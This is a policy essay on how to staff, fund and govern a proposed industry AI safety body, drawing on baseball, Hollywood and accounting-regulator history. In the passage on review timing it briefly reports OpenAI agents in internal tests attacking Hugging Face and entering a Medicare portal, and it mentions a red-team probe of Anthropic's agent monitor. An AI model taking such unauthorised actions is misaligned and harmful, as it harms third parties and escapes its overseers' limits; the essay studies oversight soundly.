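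Most of the people Landis punished were players, who were the owners' employees. He did not ban an owner until 1943, when he banned William Cox of the Philadelphia Phillies for betting on his own team. For an AI body, the equivalent of banning a player would be blacklisting an engineer, which is much easier than punishing a company that pays for the body. After Landis died in 1944, the owners reduced the commissioner's powers, so the commissioner's authority seems to have depended partly on Landis himself.

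### Hays and Breen in Hollywood

Hollywood's studios wanted a leader like Landis. By 1922 they had been through several scandals, and legislators in more than thirty states had introduced bills to censor films. The studios chose Will Hays, who knew almost nothing about making films but knew a great many politicians. He had chaired the Republican National Committee during President Harding's winning campaign and was now in Harding's cabinet as postmaster general.

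Hays was a success for the studios because he helped keep the federal government from censoring films, which was the main thing they wanted from him. He was much less successful at changing the studios' behaviour. In 1930 they adopted a Production Code on sex, crime and religion, but a studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios. The panels were lenient because each producer knew he might soon need the same favour.

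This changed in 1934, when Catholic bishops organised a campaign in which millions of people promised to stay away from indecent films. The studios' association, which Hays still ran, put Joseph Breen in charge of enforcing the Code. From that July, a member that released a film without Breen's certificate faced a fine of $25,000. The big studios also owned most of the best cinemas and agreed not to show uncertified films there. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York. Breen, a former journalist, was willing to argue over individual lines of a script and refuse a certificate if he lost, and studios generally did as he asked.

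Breen seems to have succeeded where Hays had failed less because he was a stronger man than because he started with a boycott behind him and power over the cinemas. Hays had neither in 1930. Later events support this explanation. A Supreme Court decision in 1948 led the studios to sell their cinemas. In 1953 United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a certificate, and it made money. Breen was as strict as ever, but he could no longer keep a film out of the cinemas.

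The Code he enforced was also bad in many ways, including its ban on romances between Black and white characters. A head who is good at getting members to obey will make them obey bad rules too, so it matters who writes the rules.

### A regulator who resigned before he started

William Webster seemed an even safer choice than Landis or Hays. He had been a federal judge and then director of the FBI and of the CIA. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that inspects and disciplines auditors under the SEC's supervision. On 25 October the SEC voted 3 to 2 to make Webster the board's first chairman.

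Within a week, newspapers reported that Webster had recently headed the audit committee of US Technologies, a small company whose investors had accused it of fraud. The committee had dismissed the company's outside auditors after they found problems with its financial controls. Webster had told the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, about this, but Pitt hadn't told the other commissioners before they voted. Pitt resigned on 5 November and Webster a week later, 18 days after his appointment.

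The conflict harmed Webster even without proof that he had done anything wrong, because his new job was to protect auditors who brought bad news and he had just helped to dismiss some. A much larger conflict in an unrelated field would probably have harmed him less. Early disclosure to everybody might have saved him, or might have led the SEC to choose someone else, which would still have been better for the new board.

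*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) describes a more recent case in Britain. Clifford gave up the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government, after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic. He had first tried to keep both posts, with safeguards against the conflict of interest, but that arrangement lasted five days. Members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had approved it. If he couldn't work at Anthropic while chairing a body that only funds research, it would be much harder for someone to work there while leading a body that judges Anthropic's models.

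### Five qualities that conflict

These cases and experiments suggest five qualities to look for in a head.

- Independence from members: the head doesn't gain or lose money, status or a future job depending on how one of them fares.
- Technical competence: the head can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and knows when an engineer is avoiding the question.
- Standing with government: officials return the head's calls and take a referral seriously.
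- Trust across parties: a change of president doesn't make the head useless.
- Willingness to punish: members believe the head would publicly find against a powerful company.

Nobody is likely to have all five, partly because some of them conflict. Most people who understand how frontier models work learned it at a frontier developer. They may still own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. Someone who has never worked in AI would be freer to criticise the developers but easier for them to mislead.

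A simple calculation shows how costly a suspicion of bias can be. Suppose that 10% of the models a body examines are dangerous. Its tests miss a share m of these but never reject a safe model. Suppose also that the public thinks there is a chance c that the head would approve anything from a favoured member. A dangerous model from that member then has a chance of approval of

c + (1 − c)m

The table shows how worried the public should still be about an approved model.

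| Suspected chance that the head is biased | Dangerous models that the tests miss | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 22% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.8% |

A 22% suspicion of bias therefore does as much damage as using tests that miss three times as many dangerous models. A body can hire good testers more easily than it can remove a suspicion about its head, so it should usually accept a less technically skilled head who is more independent. However, suspected bias makes a warning more believable when the warning is about the favoured member. If someone with close ties to OpenAI says that an OpenAI model is dangerous, people will have more reason to believe it than if a stranger said so, but they will have less reason if that person says it about a Google model.

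A leader's influence with the government can conflict with being trusted by both parties. A close ally of the president is useful while that president is in office, but the next president takes over in January 2029 and may regard the ally as an opponent. Someone both parties respect may have no special influence with either.

A candidate who is willing to punish members is less likely to get the job. The founding companies will choose the first head, or at least have a large say, and they have little reason to pick the person most likely to embarrass them. The baseball owners chose someone like that only in the middle of a scandal. Hays had no record of punishing anyone, which probably made him more attractive to the studios.

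### The people considered for SAFA

According to 李, SAFA's planners discussed six people in September 2026. They considered Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg for the leading posts, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. The companies hadn't formally approached some of the six, and it wasn't clear whether all of them were still under consideration. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had contacted Prabhakar about leading the body. It is unclear from the reports whether Rice and Friedberg were candidates for chief executive or chair.

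Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI policy until earlier in 2026. Before that, he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He is an example of a candidate with good access to the people now in power. That access could be valuable, since SAFA's planners lost their government support when a draft executive order stalled. But Democrats would have reason to see a head like him as the administration's choice, and a background in technology investing won't reassure critics who think the industry is examining itself.

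Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. She had earlier run DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in the 1990s the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI. A science administrator like her knows how to run a technical organisation without having built its products. The disadvantage is that the Trump administration may not welcome one of Biden's senior officials back to set standards for the same companies. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute it had inherited from Biden's, calling it CAISI, and shifted its emphasis away from safety.

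Rice was George W. Bush's national security adviser and then his secretary of state. She trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union, so she knows about agreements between rivals who don't trust each other. She also led a commission that in 2018 advised America's college sports association to give its most serious cases to independent investigators. A senior diplomat would probably do better as chair than as chief executive, because a chair can deal with presidents and company heads and leave the tests to others. But she could become another Hays, good at reassuring Washington but with little effect on what members do.

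Friedberg worked at Google in its early years, founded a company that insured farmers against bad weather, and now invests in other companies. He also co-hosts a podcast with Trump's adviser David Sacks. His experience pricing risk could be useful to a body that hopes to interest insurers. But he would have to sell any holdings in AI companies and their suppliers, and perhaps in their large customers, before the members could treat him as neutral.

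Barnes founded and runs METR, the testing non-profit. Of the six, she has the most direct experience of the work SAFA would ask outside evaluators to do. But an evaluator depends on developers for access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. If Barnes advised SAFA on certifying auditors while running METR, she would help set the standards her own organisation had to meet.

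The table compares kinds of career, with rough judgements that individuals could easily prove wrong.

| Type of candidate | Independence from members | Technical competence | Standing with government | Trust across parties | Record of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent adviser to the president | Depends on past investments | Medium | High for now | Low | None |
| Science official from the last administration | Fairly high | High, but not specific to frontier models | Low for now | Low | Little |
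| Senior diplomat | High | Low | High | Medium | Of states, not companies |
| Entrepreneur and investor | Depends on holdings | Medium | Depends on friends | Uncertain | None |
| Independent evaluator | Medium | Very high | Medium | Largely untested | Reports problems but imposes nothing |
| Director of a member company | Low | Very high | Medium | Largely untested | None |
| Founder of a member company | Low | Very high | Medium to high | Medium | None outside the company |
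| Former regulator or judge | High | Low at first | Medium | Often good | High |

The last row describes none of the six people on the list, but it does describe Landis and Mary Schapiro, who was a regulator before she ran FINRA. A retired head of an aviation, nuclear or financial regulator would know little about AI at first, but would have spent years telling powerful companies things they didn't want to hear. Members can look up such a person's past decisions and see that the threat is real, whereas they can only guess how an adviser or an investor would behave.

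On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably a former regulator as chief executive and an experienced evaluator as chief scientist. The strongest counterexample is INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, who understood reactors himself. But he came from the Navy, which could supply a reactor expert who had never worked for a utility. AI has hardly any similar source of outside experts beyond a few small testing organisations and government offices. Even METR began as a team inside a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

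Choosing a former regulator also wouldn't satisfy people who object to self-regulation itself. For example, Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Even a good head, who can make a voluntary body more honest, has no power to make companies join it.

### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Paul Christiano has perhaps the strongest scientific record of anyone on the list. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later became a senior adviser at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he has joined the boards of OpenAI and of the non-profit foundation that controls it. He sits on the foundation's safety and security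 committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices.

Christiano has a duty as a director to look after OpenAI's interests, but as SAFA's scientific adviser he would help decide which tests OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to pass. He might be fair, or even harder on OpenAI than on the others, but Google and Anthropic would have to take this on trust. They would also have to show their unreleased models to a body advised by a director of their main competitor.

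The usual solution is for an adviser to withdraw from any decision about their own company. That doesn't work well here, because the members are competitors. A ruling that delayed a Google model for two months would help OpenAI, so Christiano would have to withdraw from Google's cases too, and from Anthropic's for the same reason. Because a test might suit one company's models better than another's, he would also have to stay out of discussions about the common tests, which would leave him little to do as a scientific adviser.

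He could leave OpenAI's boards instead. This would remove the largest conflict, though he would still have worked there and might still own shares. But leaving might not make AI safer. The safety committee already has authority inside one of the leading developers, while SAFA would start by giving advice, with some of its powers still unsettled. Someone with Christiano's knowledge may well do more good where he is. SAFA could still ask him to comment publicly on its draft tests, as one expert among many, so everyone could see his recommendations and take his role at OpenAI into account.

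### Could a founder run it?

Demis Hassabis proposed the body, and there is a reasonable case for asking him to lead it, although he isn't among the six people on the reported list. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when he stopped running Google DeepMind. According to The National, he was the most notable technology figure to back King Charles's principles for AI in December.

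Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers could not easily mislead him about how a model works, and a respected outsider would need months to learn what he already knows. Other chief executives also take him seriously, as their quick praise for his plan showed. If a founder gave up a leading position in the AI race to run a safety body, the size of that sacrifice should convince rivals more than another essay would.

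The sacrifice is convincing only if he makes it. Hassabis still chairs one of the companies that SAFA would judge. He also plans to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, so he would still have a reason to care about Alphabet's success even if he left Google DeepMind. Owning shares would also be a problem. Someone with $20 million of stock in a member would lose $1 million from a ruling that cut the share price by 5%. A fall of that size is quite possible, since Alphabet's shares dropped by around 5% on the news of his job change alone.

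He could sell his shares, resign from both companies and wait a year or two before taking the post. But he couldn't easily stop caring about a laboratory he had helped to create, and he would have to judge former colleagues. Competitors would also remember where he came from, and it would be harder to deny that the body was a cartel. Baseball tried this arrangement with Herrmann, and people had good reason to doubt his fairness, even if he was fair.

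A founder is therefore much better suited to starting a safety body than to judging its members. Hassabis can persuade other chief executives to join, speak for the idea in public and commit Google to accepting the first unwelcome ruling, all without needing to be neutral.

### A head who leaves after three months

Even a good leader needs time to become credible. Chris Fall stepped down as director of CAISI in July 2026 after roughly three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

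One unexplained resignation is weak evidence, but short terms make it harder for a head to threaten members credibly. Suppose again that outsiders have a 25% chance each quarter of noticing a breach. If a member breaks a promise on the day a new head arrives, the chance that the breach comes to light before the head leaves is 25% if the head stays three months, 68% if a year and 99.7% if five years. A successor can punish an old breach, but may prefer to start on good terms with everyone.

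The vacancy also makes a candidate's standing with government harder to judge. A head of SAFA would need to agree with CAISI on who tests what, and to refer serious cases to an official with the authority to act on them. Krishnan's contacts or Rice's reputation might get a meeting with almost anyone in Washington, but CAISI, which tests frontier models, had no permanent director for them to meet.

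## How should the board, the money and the testing staff be arranged?

Even a highly respected head can do little if the members can dismiss them, cut off the money or refuse to hand over a model. The reports about SAFA don't explain how its planners would prevent any of this. But companies and policy groups published several designs for such a body in 2026, some quite detailed. The designs differ on who should be in charge.

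### The rival designs

Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body with government backing is vague about how independent the board would be. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, says only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based partly on an interview with him, says that a majority of the board would be independent and that he wants it to include winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. A board of two professors and nine company executives would fit the essay's wording but not the Axios account.

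The review "up to 30 days before release" is also vague. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the evening before launch would comply. A review before release would also have missed some of the worst incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that entered the Medicare portal were running in internal tests, which OpenAI could conduct without releasing them.

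Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory from the start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that outsiders must test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. A federal agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He and Hassabis therefore disagree more about when failing a test should have consequences than about who should run the tests.

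Some critics think Anthropic's lobbying falls short of this essay. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an article in the newsletter thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model.

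Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give private bodies much less power. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and never let the level of protection fall. The rules would cover only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

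At first, government examiners do all the checking. Once officials certify that enough competent private evaluators exist for a risk, each developer also has to hire one. In the last phase, two private evaluators examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government still does some examinations itself, and only it can decide whether a framework is good enough. In an emergency it can order a developer to stop, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court.

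Governments could also license several private bodies and let them compete. A developer that chose to join one would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This would give developers a reason to stay, which SAFA does not yet offer. The bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to inspect them and withdraw some licences. ARI, however, thinks that passing an examination should never shield a developer from liability.

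| Design | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The industry-funded body | The body, with federal help on national security | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Amodei | Presumably the government | An agency or authorised private bodies | The government |
| ARI | The government | The government, later with private evaluators | The government, subject to the courts |
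| Competing licensed bodies | The bodies, under government supervision | The bodies | Nobody, but a developer could lose its legal protection |
| SAFA as reported | SAFA | Undecided | Nobody so far |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wants an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries as well as companies. Without waiting for such a forum, Australia's government announced in November a new AI safety regulator and compulsory independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

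Pay is a strong argument for a private body. Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Congress could let a government agency pay that much, but he points out that in practice it doesn't. He also argues that a private board is now better protected from politics, because the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will but could not remove the directors of a non-profit.

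This argument works for the body Thomas has in mind, which an act of Congress would create and a public agency would supervise. SAFA would have neither a statute nor a public supervisor, so it would depend less on the president but much more on three companies. Those companies have asked for more than SAFA would provide. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a regulator under federal oversight, Amodei wants a power to block releases, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "more than voluntary commitments".

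A voluntary body might still be a useful first stage. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but wants a clear plan for making the system compulsory. SAFA's founders could write such a plan into its charter, with a date by which they will ask Congress to make its tests binding, though they can't promise that Congress will agree.

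### Who can dismiss the head?

Thomas gives the fullest account of how a board might work. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as FINRA's 12 public governors outnumber its 10 from the industry. The members would elect the industry governors together instead of each having a seat, so no company would be guaranteed a vote on the board. He accepts that founding companies may need their own seats at first.

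Independent governors can lose many votes even with a majority of two. On a board like FINRA's, with ten industry governors and twelve independents, the industry governors can reach a majority of 12 by voting together and winning over two independents. Suppose each independent has a 10% chance of siding with the industry on a given vote. The industry would then have about a 34% chance of winning any vote on which it was united, including one to dismiss a head who had just embarrassed a member.

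If dismissing the head took two-thirds of the board, or 15 votes, the industry would need five independents' votes and would succeed about 0.4% of the time if each independent decided separately. Their decisions probably wouldn't be fully separate, since an argument that persuades one may persuade others, so the real chance would be higher. But a two-thirds rule would clearly make the head harder to dismiss.

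The same rule would be a mistake for decisions against members. If publishing a critical finding took 15 votes, the twelve independents would need votes from three industry governors, and governors from rival companies might hesitate because their own companies could be next. Hollywood's producers were lenient with one another for this reason. It should therefore be hard to dismiss the head and easy to publish a finding, and a governor from the company concerned shouldn't vote on either.

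Who chooses the independent governors also matters. In Thomas's design, a nominating committee with an independent majority proposes candidates, and each candidate needs the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency can veto a candidate. Governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

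If both sides must approve each governor, companies should respect the people chosen. But the industry can also quietly keep out anyone with a reputation for being difficult, and over ten years this could matter more than the number of seats. A fairer version might let the industry reject only a limited number of candidates each year.

The first board is harder to appoint because there are no sitting independent members to approve candidates. Thomas suggests that the law could name the first independent members, or set up a selection committee that includes civil society. SAFA has no law behind it, so its founders will choose the first board unless they delegate the choice. They could ask a university or a scientific academy to pick the independent members, and let that board appoint the head for a fixed term of, say, five years.

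Thomas wants governors with judgement who are used to challenging management, and he compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. He doesn't think they need to be great scientists, because the staff would write the rules and run the tests, while the board approved rules and heard disputes. He seems right about most seats, but a board with no technical experts would have trouble telling whether its staff were doing good work.

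An independent majority doesn't guarantee a strict body. FINRA had a public majority throughout the period in which critics say it was too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokers over investors, and that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks some large firms find its fines cheaper than obeying the rules. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year that it could, though SLCG's analysis of public records identified at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it may lean towards finding fault.

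### Money that a member can't withhold

Suppose SAFA has an annual budget of $150 million and its three founders pay equal shares. If one of them dislikes a ruling and stops paying, SAFA loses $50 million a year. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover that loss for three years, which is probably long enough to replace the money or win a lawsuit. Without a reserve, SAFA would have to start dismissing staff within months, and its head would know this when deciding whether to publish the ruling.

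Fees in proportion to size would be fairer to small developers but would make the body even more dependent on large ones. If one company paid 60% of the budget, the body could hardly risk offending it. Charging for each model tested would create a different problem, because the body would earn most from the companies that brought it the most models and would want to keep their business.

Thomas would instead take the money from companies that sell computing power. They would pay a percentage of spending on computing, within limits fixed by law, and pass the cost on to all their customers. No developer could stop paying without giving up its computers. Some of the largest sellers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also AI developers, so the levy would reduce developers' influence but not remove it. The levy would also require an act of Congress.

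Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think spreading the payments is not enough (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. The three accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

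Their remedy is to split the body's work into three and fund each part differently.

- Only neutral money would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". No AI company would contribute.
- The industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software that every evaluator could use.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

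Hassabis's essay only partly answers this. He argues that the body needs substantial funding to attract world-class staff and pay for computing, and that most of it would probably have to come from the industry. That argument is fair for testing, which is expensive, but weaker for writing standards. Twenty well-paid people could write standards for perhaps $20 million a year, which a government or a group of foundations could afford. Thomas's levy doesn't meet the objection either, because AI companies would still pay much of the cost.

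Neutral money is hard to find, though, because government money comes with political pressure and some foundations have links to AI companies. It may be more realistic to make industry money difficult to withdraw. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies commit funds and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. SAFA's founders could sign such a contract without waiting for Congress, and it could require a company to keep paying for two years after leaving.

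### Should the body test models itself?

SAFA's planners could leave testing to CAISI, which already has some of the access it needs. The accounting firm EY reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release. As a government office, CAISI can also handle classified information about weapons more easily than a private body.

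But CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for ten engineers at Thomas's price. CAISI is also exposed to politics. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that people believe CAISI lost influence in a struggle between departments over which should lead on AI. Its work is also hard to judge from outside. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework the government uses to review frontier models.

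Testing models in-house would take roughly 45 engineers, who would cost $45 million a year, not counting computing. That is four and a half times CAISI's budget, but the companies planning SAFA could easily afford it. The estimate assumes that six developers each release a new model every two months, which makes 36 models a year. If the body spends 30 days on each, it would be testing about three at any time, with 15 engineers on each.

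Hassabis gives a good reason for having some testers in-house. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to pass without making it safer, so he wants the body eventually to write tests that it keeps secret from them. He would update the tests about every three months at first. A body that relies entirely on outside testers would find it harder to keep the tests secret, and might not notice when an evaluator did poor work.

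Testing in-house also creates security risks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings would be national secrets as soon as it made them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Google's plan would give some of the body's staff security clearances.

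The science of testing is also unsettled. Models soon reach top scores on existing tests, results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a developer may change a model the week after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify how a company monitors its models over time, and to admit that its early results are provisional. This is sensible, but the history of Responsible Care is a reason to test models as well as inspect procedures. ARI wants both because each can expose failures that the other misses. A test can show that a model has become dangerous and the company hasn't responded, while an inspection can show that the company never ran its tests.

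SAFA should probably have a small permanent staff to write the secret tests and repeat some of the outside evaluators' work, with CAISI handling tests that involve weapons or classified information and private evaluators doing most of the rest. Repeating even a fifth of the evaluations, chosen at random, would be a useful check. If an evaluator did ten poor evaluations, SAFA would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them.

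Thomas would also separate the people who design the tests from those who examine the companies. He would let members lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, so the rules keep up with the technology. The examiners would be permanent employees who answered to the board, because an engineer on loan from OpenAI might not want to report something embarrassing about the company.

### What the testers need to see

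An evaluator with no right of access sees only what the company wants to show. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under a confidentiality agreement.

Even long reports by the developers don't solve this. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is his main argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

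There is some evidence that closer access works. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that this person found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have done that with only the public version of Claude. But this was a single exercise on part of the system, and Anthropic had agreed to it.

An access agreement should cover models that the company uses only internally, since several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. Evaluators would need versions without the usual safeguards, to learn what a model could do if somebody removed them. They would also need the monitoring records and enough computing power to run long tests. If SAFA rented that computing power from Google, it should have a second supplier, so that a dispute with Google couldn't interrupt its tests of Gemini.

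The agreement also has to settle who sees the results. Google proposes annual audits in which the auditor works from a fixed set of documents. The company could respond to problems before the report is final, and the report would then go confidentially to the regulator. The company should have a chance to correct mistakes and fix dangerous flaws. But if the final report mentions only what remains unfixed, the regulator won't learn how serious the original problems were. The agreement could easily require the report to list each original finding alongside its repair.

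### Who pays the evaluators?

The White House Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't define independence. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment and could gain from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report. The Accord doesn't rule this out. Desai wants evaluators to disclose their business ties before starting, publish their methods, state what they left out, and have someone else review their work.

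Two evaluators linked to Anthropic have already attracted suspicion. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to Amodei's plans, notes METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies, but reports that some of METR's funding came from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

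The article doesn't give the amount or date of Open Philanthropy's funding for METR, so it's unclear whether METR has reason to fear losing the money. A past grant from a foundation is a much weaker tie than a fee from the company under review. According to thezvi, METR has also questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. The criticism is decent evidence of independence, but the agreement is not, because a friendly evaluator would have said the same. METR could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing every donor and amount, along with any free computing or model access it receives.

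The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That figure needs confirmation from one of the two companies. If it is right, Anthropic is paying Accenture $200 million a year, twenty times CAISI's budget. Accenture already had an interest in Anthropic's success, because the companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help customers use Claude.

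A large fee doesn't prove that an evaluator is biased, since putting many skilled people inside a company for five years is expensive. But a firm that can lose $200 million a year by annoying a client has an obvious reason to soften its criticism. ARI's usual safeguard, a cap on the share of an evaluator's revenue that may come from one developer, wouldn't help much here. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so the contract would be about 0.3% of that. The same cap could stop a specialist with ten employees from accepting one large job. The cap would work better if it applied to the team or division doing the evaluation.

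ARI has other safeguards that would cover the Accenture case. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would pay evaluators from that fund. Evaluators would rotate, and rules would limit staff moves between evaluators and the companies they examine. In the last phase, the developer would choose one evaluator and the government another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

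Suppose the evaluator chosen by the developer misses half of all serious problems and the one chosen by the government misses a fifth. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10% of serious problems would get past both. They would probably use similar tests and miss some of the same problems, so the true figure would be higher. SAFA could copy this arrangement without a new law by collecting the fees itself and choosing one of each member's two evaluators.

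### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged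 open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still pass on something they shouldn't. A company with embedded evaluators needs to protect its secrets. But if staff don't know what they may share, they will sensibly say less than the rules allow, and the evaluator will miss things even if the company never meant to hide them.

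Clear rules agreed in advance would help. SAFA could require each member to list the employees who may speak to evaluators and the subjects that are off limits, and to let an independent person review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. Thomas would also have each developer appoint safety officers who can report emerging risks directly to the body's board. People who approve evaluations might need a licence from the body, which they would keep if they changed employer. A law would strengthen protection from retaliation, and a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on independent verification and whistleblower protections.

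## What can the body do to a member that breaks the rules?

An evaluator who finds a breach can only report it, and at Peach Bottom a damning report changed little for more than two years. The White House Accord has no penalties, and SAFA's planners haven't announced any. A private body without legal powers could still punish a breach in several ways.

| Sanction, from mild to severe | Who must act | Why a member would feel it |
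|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The head | It starts a record that makes the next breach look worse |
| Ranking among peers | Evaluators score the members, and the head shows the scores to their chief executives | Embarrassment in front of rivals |
| Public report | The head or the board | Customers, investors and job candidates can read it |
| Loss of certification | The body's certification staff, with a right of appeal | Insurers may charge more, and some customers may leave |
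| Fine under contract | An independent panel, and a court if the member won't pay | It loses money |
| Expulsion | The board, without the member's rivals | It loses shared information and its say over the rules |
| Referral to government | The head, and then an official who is willing to act | It may face an investigation, legal penalties or an order to stop |

The first two steps take little time or money, and a warning is probably enough for a company that broke a rule by mistake. Ranking worked at INPO because the chief executives cared what their peers thought. It would work less well in a body with three members, since one must come last even if all three are excellent, so the body should also score each member against a fixed standard.

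A public report is a much bigger step, and a company that disliked its report could claim that it revealed trade secrets. Members should therefore agree to publication when they join, and have a short period to ask for deletions before a report comes out. SAFA can't yet take away a developer's certificate, because it plans to certify only auditors. If it began to certify developers too, the certificate would matter only if insurers, government buyers and other customers asked for it.

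A private body can fine only companies that have agreed to pay. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far larger than the harm it covers, although they give private associations more freedom to discipline their members. Each member could deposit money with an independent bank in advance. The body could then collect a fine from the deposit without suing, and a member that objected would have to sue to get its money back.

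Expelling a member also hurts the body, because it loses its right to inspect the developer it is most worried about. Suspending the member's vote and its access to shared information while continuing the inspections would often work better.

Starting with a private warning fits Ostrom's principle of graduated penalties. But a company that knowingly hides a dangerous release shouldn't get a warning first, so the rules should let the head skip steps when a breach is deliberate or dangerous.

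### How large would a fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will keep a rule if the fine it expects to pay is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule. If p is the chance that the body catches and punishes a breach, F is the fine and G is the gain, a fine deters when

p × F > G

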